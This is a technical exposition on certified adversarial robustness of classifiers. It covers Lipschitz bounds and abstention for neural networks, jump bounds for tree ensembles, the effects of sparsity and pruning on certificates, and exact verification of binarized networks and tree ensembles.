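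A 200-dollar payment from a one-year-old account has hidden values 3 and 1, so fraud scores 4.5 and legitimate scores 2. The lead is 2.5, which certifies a radius of 2.5/5 = 0.5. With ε = 0.4, the network returns "fraud" because the lead exceeds the permitted change of 2. With ε = 0.6, the permitted change is 3, which exceeds the lead, so the network abstains.

That abstention is unnecessary. Around this payment, the lead of fraud is 3a − 2b − 1.5, and its steepest slope is $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}\approx3.61$. The nearest payment with a different class is 2.5/3.61 ≈ 0.69 away, beyond the radius of 0.6. The bound of 5 is too high because it combines the worst cases of both layers, which no single change of input produces together. The first layer doubles only changes in the amount, while the last layer is more sensitive to the account's age.

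### Why the bound is loose and what training does about it

In a deep network, this error multiplies. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, although together they return any positive input unchanged. After ten such pairs, the bound exceeds a million, but the true constant is still 1.

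Ordinary networks also tend to be steep in practice. Around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

Rescaling the scores can't fix this. Chiron and colleagues note that dividing every score by the same number shrinks the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the certified radius doesn't change. To increase the radius, training has to raise the margin relative to the constant.

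Leino and colleagues treat abstention as an extra class that is never the right answer. Standard training then penalizes the network whenever its lead is too small for its slope bound. Training can reduce this penalty by widening the lead or lowering the layer norms. On CIFAR-10, this method lowered the upper bound on the slope to 15.8, several orders of magnitude below an ordinary network's bound. A search for steep pairs of inputs showed that the true maximum slope was at least 11.0, so the bound was at most about 44% too high.

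Many later designs constrain the layers directly. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so the product bound for a stack of such matrices is exactly 1, which is also the stack's true maximum slope. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes these matrices as both the basis of tight bounds and the main obstacle to scaling, because keeping them orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. ReLU discards differences between negative values, so a ReLU network with constrained layers often doesn't reach the slope it is allowed. Leino and colleagues got better results with MinMax, which sorts pairs of values and so preserves the vector's length.

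A more basic objection is that a single global constant must bound the slope at the steepest point in the whole domain, which may be far from any real input. Leino and colleagues respond by proving that if a classifier's local slope bounds can certify a finite set of points at radius ε, there is another classifier that gives those points the same classes and certifies them all with one global constant. Certified points of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the new classifier's boundary can lie halfway between them, and its score can be the distance to that boundary. The theorem removes the objection in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

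A low Lipschitz constant also reduces accuracy. Chiron and colleagues found that a network limited to a constant of 1 was much less accurate than one limited to 32. When classes lie close together, a network with a low constant cannot change its output sharply enough between them, so it has to spread its confidence across them.

### The 2021 experiments

On MNIST, Leino and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 95.7% at an L2 radius of 0.3 and 62.8% at 1.58, where the best earlier deterministic method in their comparison reached 47.9%. On CIFAR-10, they reached 58.4% at a radius of 36/255, up from 51.3%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which is harder, they reached 22.4%, up from 20.1%.

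The method certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds because the slope bound is the same for every image. The fastest competing method took 5.8 seconds.

Tobler and colleagues later found serious errors in the published code. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This left the network's outputs essentially unchanged but made the code compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Another error made the code certify any input whose scores were all equal.

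One source of error is the power method, which Leino and colleagues used to compute spectral norms. It approaches the true norm from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and checked their code with a program verifier. On an MNIST network trained by the original method, the new code certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, and the old code certified 95.76%. The flaws therefore made little difference for this untampered model, but the old code could have badly misled the buyer of a tampered one.

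### Results in 2025 and 2026

LipNeXt, from a team that includes one of the 2021 authors, has the highest certified accuracy at nearly every radius in the team's own comparison. Its training updates keep its matrices orthogonal, and it mixes neighbouring parts of an image by shifting values one position sideways, which preserves length exactly. The largest version has two billion parameters. The table compares it with the 2021 results and with BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues, using the figures that Hu and colleagues report for both newer networks. The last column gives results when the training data also includes artificial images from a generative model.

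| Dataset | L2 radius | Leino and colleagues, 2021 | BRONet, 2025 | LipNeXt, 2026 | LipNeXt with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 58.4% | 70.6% | 73.2% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | – | 42.5% | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | – | 40.2% | 44.1% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 22.4% | 29.0% | 35.0% | – |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | – | 37.6% | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 1 | – | – | 22.4% | – |

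Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from extra data. Adding generated images raised BRONet from 70.6% to 78.3%, a larger gain than switching from BRONet to LipNeXt without them. The ranking also depends on the radius. At 108/255 and without extra data, the older AOL network certified 49.0% of images, more than either newer design, but it classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt.

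These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. An L2 radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one value by 36 levels, or all of them by about two thirds of a level each.

Each percentage in the table is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a local certificate. A buyer can use it to estimate how often the network will answer correctly instead of abstaining or making a mistake. The guarantee for pairs is global and, by the argument above, holds at twice the radius, so a network that abstains by the rule at 36/255 never gives different classes to two images within 72/255 of each other.

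Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to save computation, so the validity of its constant depends on rounding throughout the pipeline. Checking the new figures with a verified certifier would be reassuring after the errors in the 2021 code. The certifier by Tobler and colleagues handles only plain ReLU networks without added constants, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.95% at about the same radius as the table's 36/255.

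### Why a stump has no slope limit

Brau and colleagues observe that every function with a Lipschitz constant is continuous. A stump jumps at its threshold, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose the fraud detector's score came only from its first stump, which contributes +0.8 for amounts of 150 dollars or more and −0.5 below that. Between 149.99 and 150 dollars the score rises by 1.3, a slope of 130 per dollar. Between 149.9999 and 150 dollars the slope is 13,000 per dollar. For any proposed constant L, the slope exceeds L between 150 dollars and any amount less than 1.3/L dollars below it.

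The two payments differ in one feature, so the distance between them is the same in L1, L2 and L-infinity, and the argument rules out all three. It applies to any tree ensemble whose score jumps along a continuous feature, however small the jump.

Rounding the amounts to whole cents produces a finite constant, because different amounts are then at least a cent apart. But that constant is 130 per dollar, and dividing the highest score, 0.8, by 130 certifies a radius of about 0.6 cents. Since this is less than a cent, the certificate covers only the original payment.

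Attention, the core operation in language models, is continuous but has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs, so the method requires modified attention layers. For trees, whose scores are step functions, averaging the score over random changes to the input gives it a finite slope. Two other bounds apply to the tree without averaging.

### A bound on the jump within a window

The proof for pairs used only a limit on how much the score changes between two inputs within ε. We can define that limit without dividing by distance:

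$$J(\varepsilon)=\sup_{\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon}|s(x)-s(x')|.$$

By the same addition as before, a two-class model that abstains whenever |s(x)| ≤ J(ε)/2 never assigns different classes to two inputs within ε of each other. J(ε) is finite for every tree ensemble because the score takes finitely many values. The small-neighbourhood property of Chen, Liao and colleagues is a bound of this kind, with features measured in standard deviations.

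For the stump, J(ε) is 1.3 for every positive ε, because even the narrowest window can straddle the threshold. The rule therefore abstains at scores up to 0.65. It returns "fraud" at 150 dollars and above but abstains on every smaller payment, even one of five dollars, so the guarantee is true but close to useless. The rule will abstain on at least one side of the threshold for any single stump that predicts both classes, because half the stump's jump is at least as large as the smaller of its two scores.

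An ensemble can spread the same rise over many thresholds. Replace the stump with thirteen smaller ones, at 110, 120 and so on up to 230 dollars, each adding 0.1 to a starting score of −0.5. A change of 20 dollars now crosses at most two thresholds, so J(20) = 0.2 and the rule abstains only at scores from −0.1 to 0.1. The model answers "legitimate" below 140 dollars and "fraud" from 170 dollars upward. For any two amounts, the staircase satisfies

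$$|s(x)-s(x')|\le0.01\,|x-x'|+0.1.$$

This is the slope bound of a straight ramp plus the height of one step, 0.1. The 0.1 remains however close the two amounts are, but for a fixed window it may be small enough to tolerate.

For larger ensembles, a designer can bound J(ε) by finding, for each tree, the largest difference between two leaves whose boxes lie within ε of each other, and adding up these differences. Like the product of layer norms, this sum can be loose, because the worst cases of different trees may never occur together. It also ignores where an input lies relative to the thresholds. Calzavara and colleagues avoid this second problem by abstaining only outside a region where they have proved the tree stable.

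### A bound per changed feature

Under L0 distance, tiny gaps cannot occur, because two different inputs differ in at least one feature and so are at least 1 apart. The stump's score changes by at most 1.3 when the amount changes and does not depend on any other feature, so its L0 constant is 1.3. Chen, Liao and colleagues describe the limit c in their stability property as effectively a Lipschitz constant for this distance.

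The same abstention rule works here. If an attacker can replace k features and each can move the score by at most c, the model abstains when |s(x)| ≤ kc/2. If the attacker can change the amount, the single stump again never answers "legitimate". If the attacker controls only the device, the threshold is zero, and the stump never needs to abstain because its score is never zero.

Networks have the opposite problem. In the small fraud network above, the fraud score grows without limit as the amount rises, so changing the amount alone can change the score by any amount, and no finite L0 constant exists. If the bank caps payments at 10,000 dollars, the constant is finite but large, at 298.5, because raising the payment from zero to the cap changes the score by that much.

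## What sparsity does to a certificate

Slope bounds for deep networks are loose because they combine the worst cases of several layers. A linear classifier has only one layer, so its bound is exact and the effect of sparsity is visible in the weights.

### The exact certificate for a linear score

Let the score be $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where the sign gives the class. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the score changes by w·δ, whatever the input was. The largest possible drop therefore depends only on the weights and how large δ can be.

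- **L-infinity:** the attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score. Feature j contributes ε|w_j|, so the total drop is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights times ε.
- **L2:** by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most the product of the two lengths. The attacker reaches this limit by moving directly against w, which gives a drop of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.
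- **L1:** the attacker spends the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, for a drop of $\varepsilon\max_j|w_j|$.
- **L0:** the attacker replaces k features. If feature j ranges from $l_j$ to $u_j$, replacing it lowers the score by at most $|w_j|(u_j-l_j)$, and the largest total drop is the sum of the k largest of these products.

If D is the largest drop, every input with |s(x)| > D has a local certificate, so computing D once certifies all of them. For L-infinity, L2 and L1 on an unbounded domain, the attack that achieves D changes the class of every input with |s(x)| < D. The stable region is therefore everything outside a band around the decision boundary. Under L2, the band extends exactly ε on each side.

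On a bounded domain the test remains sound, but some inputs inside the band are also stable, because attacking them would need a value outside the domain. The same happens under L0, since a feature already at its worst value can't lower the score any further. An exact check therefore adds up the k largest drops available from that particular input.

D also equals J(ε), the largest score change within a window, so a linear classifier can use the earlier abstention rule with a threshold of D/2.

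### Four copies of one feature

Suppose a dataset records the same yes-or-no fact four times, as +1 or −1, so that every genuine input is either (1, 1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, −1, −1). One classifier has weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1, 1), both with b = 0. Both score 4 on the first input and −4 on the second, so their scores are identical on all genuine data. But an attacker can change each copy separately to any value from −1 to 1.

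| Distance | Largest drop, weights (4, 0, 0, 0) | Largest drop, weights (1, 1, 1, 1) | Radius, (4, 0, 0, 0) | Radius, (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4ε | 4ε | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 4ε | 2ε | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 4ε | ε | 1 | 4 |
| L0 | 8 for one feature | 2 per feature | 0 features | 1 feature |

The radius is the distance at which the score reaches zero or, for L0, the number of features that an attacker can replace without changing the class. Changing the first feature from 1 to −1 lowers the sparse model's score from 4 to −4, but lowers the other model's score only from 4 to 2.

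The two models also differ on inputs outside the genuine data. Four features with values of ±1 give 16 possible inputs. An attacker who flips the first feature changes the sparse model's class on all 16. If a score of zero counts as positive, the model with equal weights keeps its class on six of them, whichever single feature the attacker flips.

The result reverses if the attacker controls only the last three features. The sparse model does not use them, so the attack cannot change its output at any input, while the other model's output falls from 4 to −2 when the attacker flips all three. Sparsity prevents attacks through unused features but makes the model more sensitive to changes in the features it uses.

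The earlier spam detector has a hundred features but scores an account as 0.6 times the links per tweet, minus 0.002 times the followers, minus 0.5. An account with 3 links per tweet and 100 followers scores 1.1. Nothing a spammer does to the 98 unused features can change any account's class. But the spammer can bring this account's score just below zero by buying 551 more followers.

Copies are a special case because they are all equally informative. Suppose instead that a second feature repeats the first at half strength, as ±0.5. With weights (1, 0), a genuine positive input scores 1 and has a radius of 1 under both L-infinity and L2. With weights (1, 1), it scores 1.5. The L-infinity radius falls to 1.5/2 = 0.75, while the L2 radius rises to 1.5/1.41 ≈ 1.06. The weak feature is therefore worth keeping when defending against L2 changes but not L-infinity changes.

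This preference affects training. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) note in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, has to keep $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ small in a linear model if the attacks are limited in L-infinity. They call this equivalent to L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of absolute weights and tends to set many weights to zero, though it is only close to equivalent. Adversarial training subtracts the term from each example's margin, so its effect on the weights fades once the margins are wide, whereas an L1 penalty applies however wide they are.

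### Codes with few active entries

A model can also be sparse in the number of units it activates for each input. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, prove a certificate for a classifier of this kind. It first describes the input as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary, and then applies a linear classifier to the coefficients. If the columns of D are the patterns, or "atoms", each of length 1, the code of x is

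$$\varphi(x)=\arg\min_z\ \tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes large coefficients, so a larger λ leaves more of them at zero.

The certificate depends on how close the unused atoms are to entering the code. An atom's slack is λ minus its absolute correlation with the part of x that the code fails to reconstruct. At the optimum, the slack is zero for every atom in use and at least zero for the rest. The encoder gap $\tau_s(x)$ is the (s+1)-th smallest slack, so all but s atoms have a slack of at least $\tau_s(x)$.

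In the simplest dictionary, each atom is a separate input feature. The encoder moves every feature towards zero by λ and sets any feature smaller than λ to zero. With λ = 0.3, the input (0.9, 0.1, 0.05) gets the code (0.6, 0, 0). The second feature would have to grow by 0.2 and the third by 0.25 to enter the code, so the gap for s = 1 is 0.2.

The theorem guarantees the class against every L2 change of size ε or less, provided that

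$$\varepsilon\le\min\left\{\frac{\tau_s(x)}{2},\ \frac{\rho(x)\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c}\right\}.$$

Here ρ(x) is the winning class's lead and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The constant $\eta_s$ bounds how much the dictionary can stretch or shrink the squared length of a code with s nonzero entries, and it approaches 1 when atoms are nearly alike. The first limit keeps the weakly correlated atoms out of the code. Within that limit, the code moves at most $1/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$ times as far as the input, so the second limit is a margin divided by a slope.

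Computing $\eta_s$ exactly is generally intractable, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with an upper bound computed from the correlations between atoms, which keeps the certificate sound. They also try every $s$ and use the largest certified radius.

This certificate is local because both the gap and the lead depend on x. No slack can exceed λ, so no certified radius can exceed λ/2, however large the lead. Sulam and colleagues trained two models on MNIST with 256 atoms each, one with λ set to 0.2 and the other to 0.3. These can certify radii of at most 0.1 and 0.15, respectively. Raising λ raises this limit but produces cruder codes, which can reduce accuracy.

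On 200 test images, the sparse-coding certificate achieved certified accuracy comparable to randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input. Smoothing needed heavy computation and a separate model for each noise level, and its certificates had a 0.01% chance of error. The sparse-coding certificate is deterministic and takes little computation once the code is known.

### Units that stay off

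ReLU networks also have many inactive units, but no explicit penalty keeps them inactive. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, use the units that are furthest from switching on. A unit with weights $w_i$ and constant $b_i$ outputs zero on a layer input t when $w_i\cdot t+b_i\le0$. It keeps doing so for any L2 change to t of at most

$$\frac{|w_i\cdot t+b_i|}{\|w_i\|_2}.$$

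Within that distance, we can delete the unit from the calculation without changing the network's output. The remaining weight matrices are smaller, and their spectral norms are never larger than those of the full matrices. The product of these norms is therefore a slope bound at least as tight as the global one, but it holds only near x. The certified radius is the smaller of two numbers: the distance within which all deleted units stay off, and the margin divided by the local slope bound.

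The small fraud network from the previous section scores fraud as 1.5 max(2a − 1, 0) and legitimate as 2 max(b, 0), with the amount a in hundreds of dollars and the account's age b in years. A 25-dollar payment from a six-month-old account scores 0 for fraud and 1 for legitimate. The scores differ by 1, so the global slope bound of 5 certifies a radius of 1/5 = 0.2.

The first unit is off at 25 dollars and stays off up to 50 dollars, a distance of 0.25. Without that unit, the slope bound falls from 5 to 2, and the lead of 1 would allow a radius of 0.5. The certified radius is the smaller of these two distances, 0.25, which is larger than the 0.2 allowed by the original slope bound. The nearest payment with a different class is about 0.49 away.

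Deleting a unit doesn't always help. If the same payment comes from a one-year-old account, the lead is 2 and the global bound certifies a radius of 0.4. The first unit can switch on at 0.25, so deleting it is valid only up to that distance, and it is better to delete nothing. In a larger network, deleting more units lowers the slope bound but shortens the distance over which the deletions are valid. Muthukumar and Sulam find the best compromise by a binary search over the radius. For each candidate radius, they go through the layers in order and delete every unit that is certain to stay off within it.

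In their two-layer MNIST network, no test image activated more than half the units in either layer. They report that the reduced slope bound is typically two to three times smaller than the global one. How the sparse certificate compared with other local methods depended on how the network was trained. For ordinary networks, RecurJac, a method that bounds the network's slopes layer by layer, certified the most images. For networks trained to make the rows of each weight matrix closer to orthogonal, the sparse certificate was the best on MNIST and among the best on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It also needed much less computation.

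Inactive units do not by themselves improve the global constant. In the fraud network, the lead has a slope of at most 2 wherever the first unit is off, but a slope of 3.61 where both units are on. The global constant must therefore be at least 3.61, no matter how many payments leave the first unit off.

These local certificates can still provide a global guarantee. Both methods compute a radius quickly enough to run on every input, so the classifier can abstain whenever the radius is below ε/2. By the midpoint argument of Leino and colleagues, the classifier then never gives different classes to two inputs within ε of each other, provided the domain contains their midpoint. Sparsity reduces how often it abstains.

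### Faster proofs and stronger models

Sparse weights also make exact verification faster, and a table of certified accuracies can make this look like an improvement in robustness. Xiao and colleagues used a verifier that translates the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Deleting a weight removes a term from the constraints. Solving time depends mainly on the ReLUs that are on for some allowed changes to the input and off for others. The solver may have to consider both cases for each of these ReLUs, so solving time can grow exponentially with the number of them.

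They added one measure at a time to adversarial training on MNIST. Every proof is a local certificate for an L-infinity radius of 0.1.

| Training, each row adding to the one above | Test accuracy | Proved within the time limit | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| L1 regularization | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| Deleting weights below 0.001 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
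| Replacing ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Penalty on unstable ReLUs | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with an hour for each. The other rows cover all 10,000 test images, with two minutes for each.

The penalty in the last row uses bounds on each ReLU's input. If the input stays between l and u for every allowed change, and l and u have the same sign, the ReLU cannot switch. The penalty, $-\tanh(1+lu)$, is lower when the signs match than when they differ. Interval arithmetic computes the bounds one layer at a time, using the range of each value in the previous layer.

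The last step raised the proved share by 2.75 percentage points, but accuracy under a strong attack barely changed, from 95.12% to 95.13%. True robust accuracy lies between the proved share and the accuracy under attack. Most likely, the two networks are about equally robust and the solver timed out less often on the second.

On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, the proved share rose from 7.09% to 20.27% with the penalty, while accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78% and ordinary accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. True robust accuracy lies between the proved share and accuracy under attack, so it is between 7% and 31% without the penalty and between 20% and 27% with it. The penalty may therefore have made the network less robust while nearly tripling the number of proofs. A buyer who needs proofs might still choose the network trained with the penalty, but the increase in proofs is not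 evidence that this network is harder to attack.

These gains would carry over only partly to a global proof. The stability penalty reduces switching near each training image, but a global proof has to cover the whole domain, where many of the same ReLUs switch. Deleted weights, however, are absent at every input, and so are the ReLUs that Xiao and colleagues replaced. ReLUs that were on for less than 10% of the training images became constant functions, and those that were off for less than 10% became linear functions.

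### Proofs through a pruned copy

If an engineer prunes a network only to make the proof easier, the proof covers the pruned copy and has to be extended to the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a condition for doing this. Suppose that, for every allowed change to x, each class's score differs by at most τ between the original and the copy. The lead of one class over another then differs by at most 2τ. If the copy's lead always stays above 2τ, the original is robust at x. If some allowed change brings the copy's lead down to −2τ or lower, the original isn't robust at x. If the copy's smallest lead is between those values, the original may or may not be robust at x.

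With τ = 0.3, for example, a lead of 0.7 in the pruned copy guarantees a lead of at least 0.1 in the original. The certificate is local. Pruning saves computation by reducing the number of binary variables the solver must handle, but a loose bound on τ can cancel this benefit.

The same argument gives a global result for tree ensembles, where τ is easy to bound. Suppose we delete some trees from a boosted ensemble, and the largest absolute leaf values of the deleted trees add up to 0.3. Then no input's score changes by more than 0.3. If we prove that an attacker can move the smaller ensemble's score by at most c, then the attacker can move the original ensemble's score by at most c + 0.6.

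Other work prunes the model that will be deployed. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) argues that pruning a control policy, a network that chooses actions for a simulated robot, lowers its global Lipschitz constant and so improves its certified robustness. In the experiments, robustness rose until about 40% pruning for a hopping robot. For a walking robot, it rose at first but collapsed beyond 50%. Some limit is inevitable, because a policy with no weights would be perfectly stable but useless.

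The claim about the Lipschitz constant also needs a qualification. Setting a weight to zero always lowers a bound based on the sum of absolute weights, but it can raise the spectral norm. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{has norm }1.41,\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{has norm }1.62.$$

Deleting a whole row or column of a weight matrix can never raise its norm, so Muthukumar and Sulam's reduced bound is safe. Deleting a single weight can raise the norm if that weight was offsetting part of another weight's effect, so an engineer has to compute the Lipschitz constant again after pruning individual weights.

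### Binarized and logic-gate networks

A binarized network's weights are all −1 or 1, with 0 also allowed if the network is sparse, and its hidden units output only 0 or 1. Its score is therefore a step function, like a tree ensemble's, so it has no useful slope bound. However, exact verification is easier because each unit only compares a count with a threshold.

Suppose a unit outputs 1 when $x_1-x_2+x_4\ge1$. Its third input has a weight of zero and drops out. Since $-x_2$ equals "not $x_2$" minus 1, the condition is the same as

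$$x_1+(\text{not }x_2)+x_4\ge2,$$

so the unit checks whether at least two of three statements are true. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, translate every unit in this way. They round the input values to a fixed grid, which leaves a finite set of allowed changes around each image, and add the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the right one. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then either finds a successful attack or proves that none exists. The proof also avoids the rounding errors that can invalidate exact proofs for ordinary networks.

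Standard SAT solvers break each count into many small clauses. Jia and Rinard changed the solver to keep a running count instead. For example, if a unit allows at most five true statements and five are already true, the solver immediately sets the rest to false. This change made the solver more than a hundred times faster.

Their results also show that the location of the zeros matters. The usual method sets every weight below a cutoff to zero. This tends to leave the convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, much denser than the others, so verification can be slow even if the network as a whole is sparse. A training method that spread the zeros more evenly made verification 100 to 100,000 times faster. A penalty that favoured small thresholds in the counts sped it up further, by up to thousands of times.

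Jia and Rinard verified binarized networks 338 to 2,441 times faster than an exact method verified real-valued networks with the same architecture. The proved accuracy was comparable in most cases, so the gain is mainly in speed. All the certificates are local and cover L-infinity changes to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Binarization can reduce accuracy even on unperturbed images. A small binarized network trained without any defence classified only 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

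*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended exact verification to networks that combine binarized and ordinary parts. Its solver can verify these networks because it handles arithmetic as well as logic.

Logic-gate networks are sparser still. Each unit takes two values from the previous layer and applies a Boolean operation chosen during training, such as "and" or "exclusive or". The gates are already logical formulas, so a SAT solver needs no translation of weights. But in the standard design, the network predicts the class whose group of output gates has the most ones, so the encoding must also include those counts. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses a SAT solver to check global robustness and fairness, whereas the other exact methods in this section check one input at a time. In its initial experiments,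 which included a five-class dataset, verification was efficient and predictive performance was good. The paper describes these experiments as a first step and leaves complex image classification to future work.

A solver's speed on local queries poorly predicts its speed on global ones. A local query fixes an image and lets each pixel vary within a narrow range, which determines whether many units are active or inactive before the search begins. A global query about pairs of inputs leaves the starting input free and needs a copy of the network for each input. Sparse connections make both copies smaller, but the solver still has to search the whole domain.

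## Propagating boxes through trees to find the stable region

A verifier can cover many starting inputs at once by treating them as a box, which is the set of all inputs whose features each fall within a given interval or set of categories. Boxes suit trees because a threshold test cuts a box into two smaller boxes. The verifier follows these pieces down to the leaves to find every class that inputs in the original box can receive.

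### One tree

In the fraud tree from the first section, all Android payments from 100 to 300 dollars form a box. The test at 150 dollars cuts this box in two. The part below 150 dollars reaches a legitimate leaf, the rest reaches the leaf for Android fraud, and nothing reaches the iPhone leaves. If the box starts at 160 dollars instead, all of it reaches the fraud leaf, so one pass proves that the tree classifies every payment in the box as fraud. That pass also gives a local certificate to each payment whose permitted changes stay inside the box.

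This procedure is exact for a single tree of any depth. Ranzato and Zanella (2020) explain in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that the part of a box that satisfies a condition on one feature is itself a box, so the verifier never has to approximate it with a larger shape. Their method comes from program analysis, where a verifier runs a program on whole sets of values instead of single values. A tree that tests the sum or difference of two features would cut boxes diagonally, and the verifier would need octagons.

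The linear-time check by Chen, Zhang and colleagues measures the distance from one input to the leaf boxes. Computing all the boxes first takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Updating the distance on the way down the tree makes the time proportional to the number of nodes alone.

### Several trees

Suppose tree A contributes +0.8 for amounts of 150 dollars or more and −0.5 below that, while tree B contributes +0.6 for amounts below 100 dollars and −0.4 from 100 dollars upward. If we pass the full range of amounts through each tree separately and add the largest values, we get an upper bound of 1.4. The actual totals are 0.1 below 100 dollars, −0.9 from 100 up to 150, and 0.4 from 150 upward, so the highest possible total is 0.4. The bound for each tree is exact, but their sum is loose because no payment can reach both leaves, which would require an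 amount that is at least 150 dollars and also below 100.

The sum is still sound, and computing it takes one visit to each leaf. It is also tight enough to prove some claims. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, used it to check that a classifier's class probabilities lie between 0 and 1 at every possible input. Random forests passed in a fraction of a second. Each of their leaves stores probabilities, so the average can't fall outside that range. For boosted trees, the sum was too loose, and an exact check of 25 trees of depth 15 with six input features took almost two and a half hours.

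### Why networks lose precision with depth

Interval arithmetic does the same job for a network, but it loses precision at every layer that mixes features. Suppose a layer turns two inputs into $u=x_1+x_2$ and $v=x_1-x_2$, and the next layer computes $u+v$ and $u-v$. We can add constants that keep all values positive, so ReLU changes nothing. If each input ranges over an interval of width 2, $u$ and $v$ each have width 4, and interval arithmetic gives $u+v$ a width of 8. But $u+v$ is $2x_1$ plus a constant, so its true width is 4.

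The error arises because the possible pairs (u, v) form a tilted square, and the smallest box around that square has corners that no input reaches. Each further pair of such layers doubles the error, so after ten pairs the computed width is 1,024 times too large.

A deeper tree only makes more cuts, which lose no precision. With a tree ensemble, the verifier loses precision when it adds up the trees' outputs. Cutting the starting box at every threshold removes this error, because each tree is then constant on every piece. Cutting a neural network's input box into smaller pieces also tightens the interval bounds, but they usually don't become exact because the score still varies within each piece.

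### Leaves that fit together

An exact answer for an ensemble requires determining which leaves can occur together. Chen, Zhang and colleagues turn this into a graph problem. Each node is a leaf whose box overlaps the starting box, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. With K trees, a clique of K leaves contains one leaf from each tree.

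Every such clique corresponds to a real input, because boxes that overlap in pairs all share a point. Other shapes can lack this property. Three discs, for example, can overlap in pairs without sharing a point. Along each feature, the boxes are intervals. The interval with the highest lower end overlaps the one with the lowest upper end, and every other interval contains that overlap. Choosing a value from the overlap for each feature gives a point that lies in all the boxes. The largest total leaf value among the K-leaf cliques is therefore exactly the highest score in the starting box.

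With K trees, n leaves per tree and d features, the search takes time of order $n^K$ or $(2Kn)^d$, whichever is smaller. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, $8^{100}$ is far too large to be practical, but with only two features $(2Kn)^d$ is about 2.6 million. Exact verification is therefore manageable for a model that is sparse, meaning that it uses very few features, even if it has many trees.

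For larger problems, Chen, Zhang and colleagues merge trees in groups of two to four. They list every compatible combination of leaves within each group, then add up the best value from each group. The sum is a sound bound that tightens as they merge groups into larger ones, and stopping at any stage still gives a valid certificate.

On HIGGS, the dataset with the largest gain in speed, an exact solver took 68 minutes per input and found that the smallest harmful change averaged 0.0028. The merging method certified an average of 0.0022 in 1.3 seconds. A linear relaxation, which lets the solver's yes-or-no variables take fractional values, certified only 0.00035 and took 50 minutes. Most efficient verifiers for neural networks rely on similar relaxations, but the approach works poorly for the trees here.

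These experiments all start from a box around one test input, but the method accepts any box. For example, a box can let one pixel take every value while the others stay fixed, to test whether that pixel alone can change the class. If the box is the whole domain, the method can only show that a useful classifier assigns more than one class, so finding the stable region requires many smaller boxes.

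### Ensembles of stumps

For stumps, exact verification under L-infinity needs no search, because each stump tests only one feature. First add together all the stumps that test the same feature. This gives one step function $g_j$ per feature, and the score is their sum. An L-infinity attacker can move every feature within its own interval, regardless of what happens to the others, so

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}s(x')=\sum_j\ \min_{|u-x_j|\le\varepsilon}g_j(u).$$

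The right-hand side is exact because the attacker can reach the worst value of every feature at the same time. In terms of the graph, leaf boxes for different features always overlap. Computing each minimum only requires checking the steps inside one interval.

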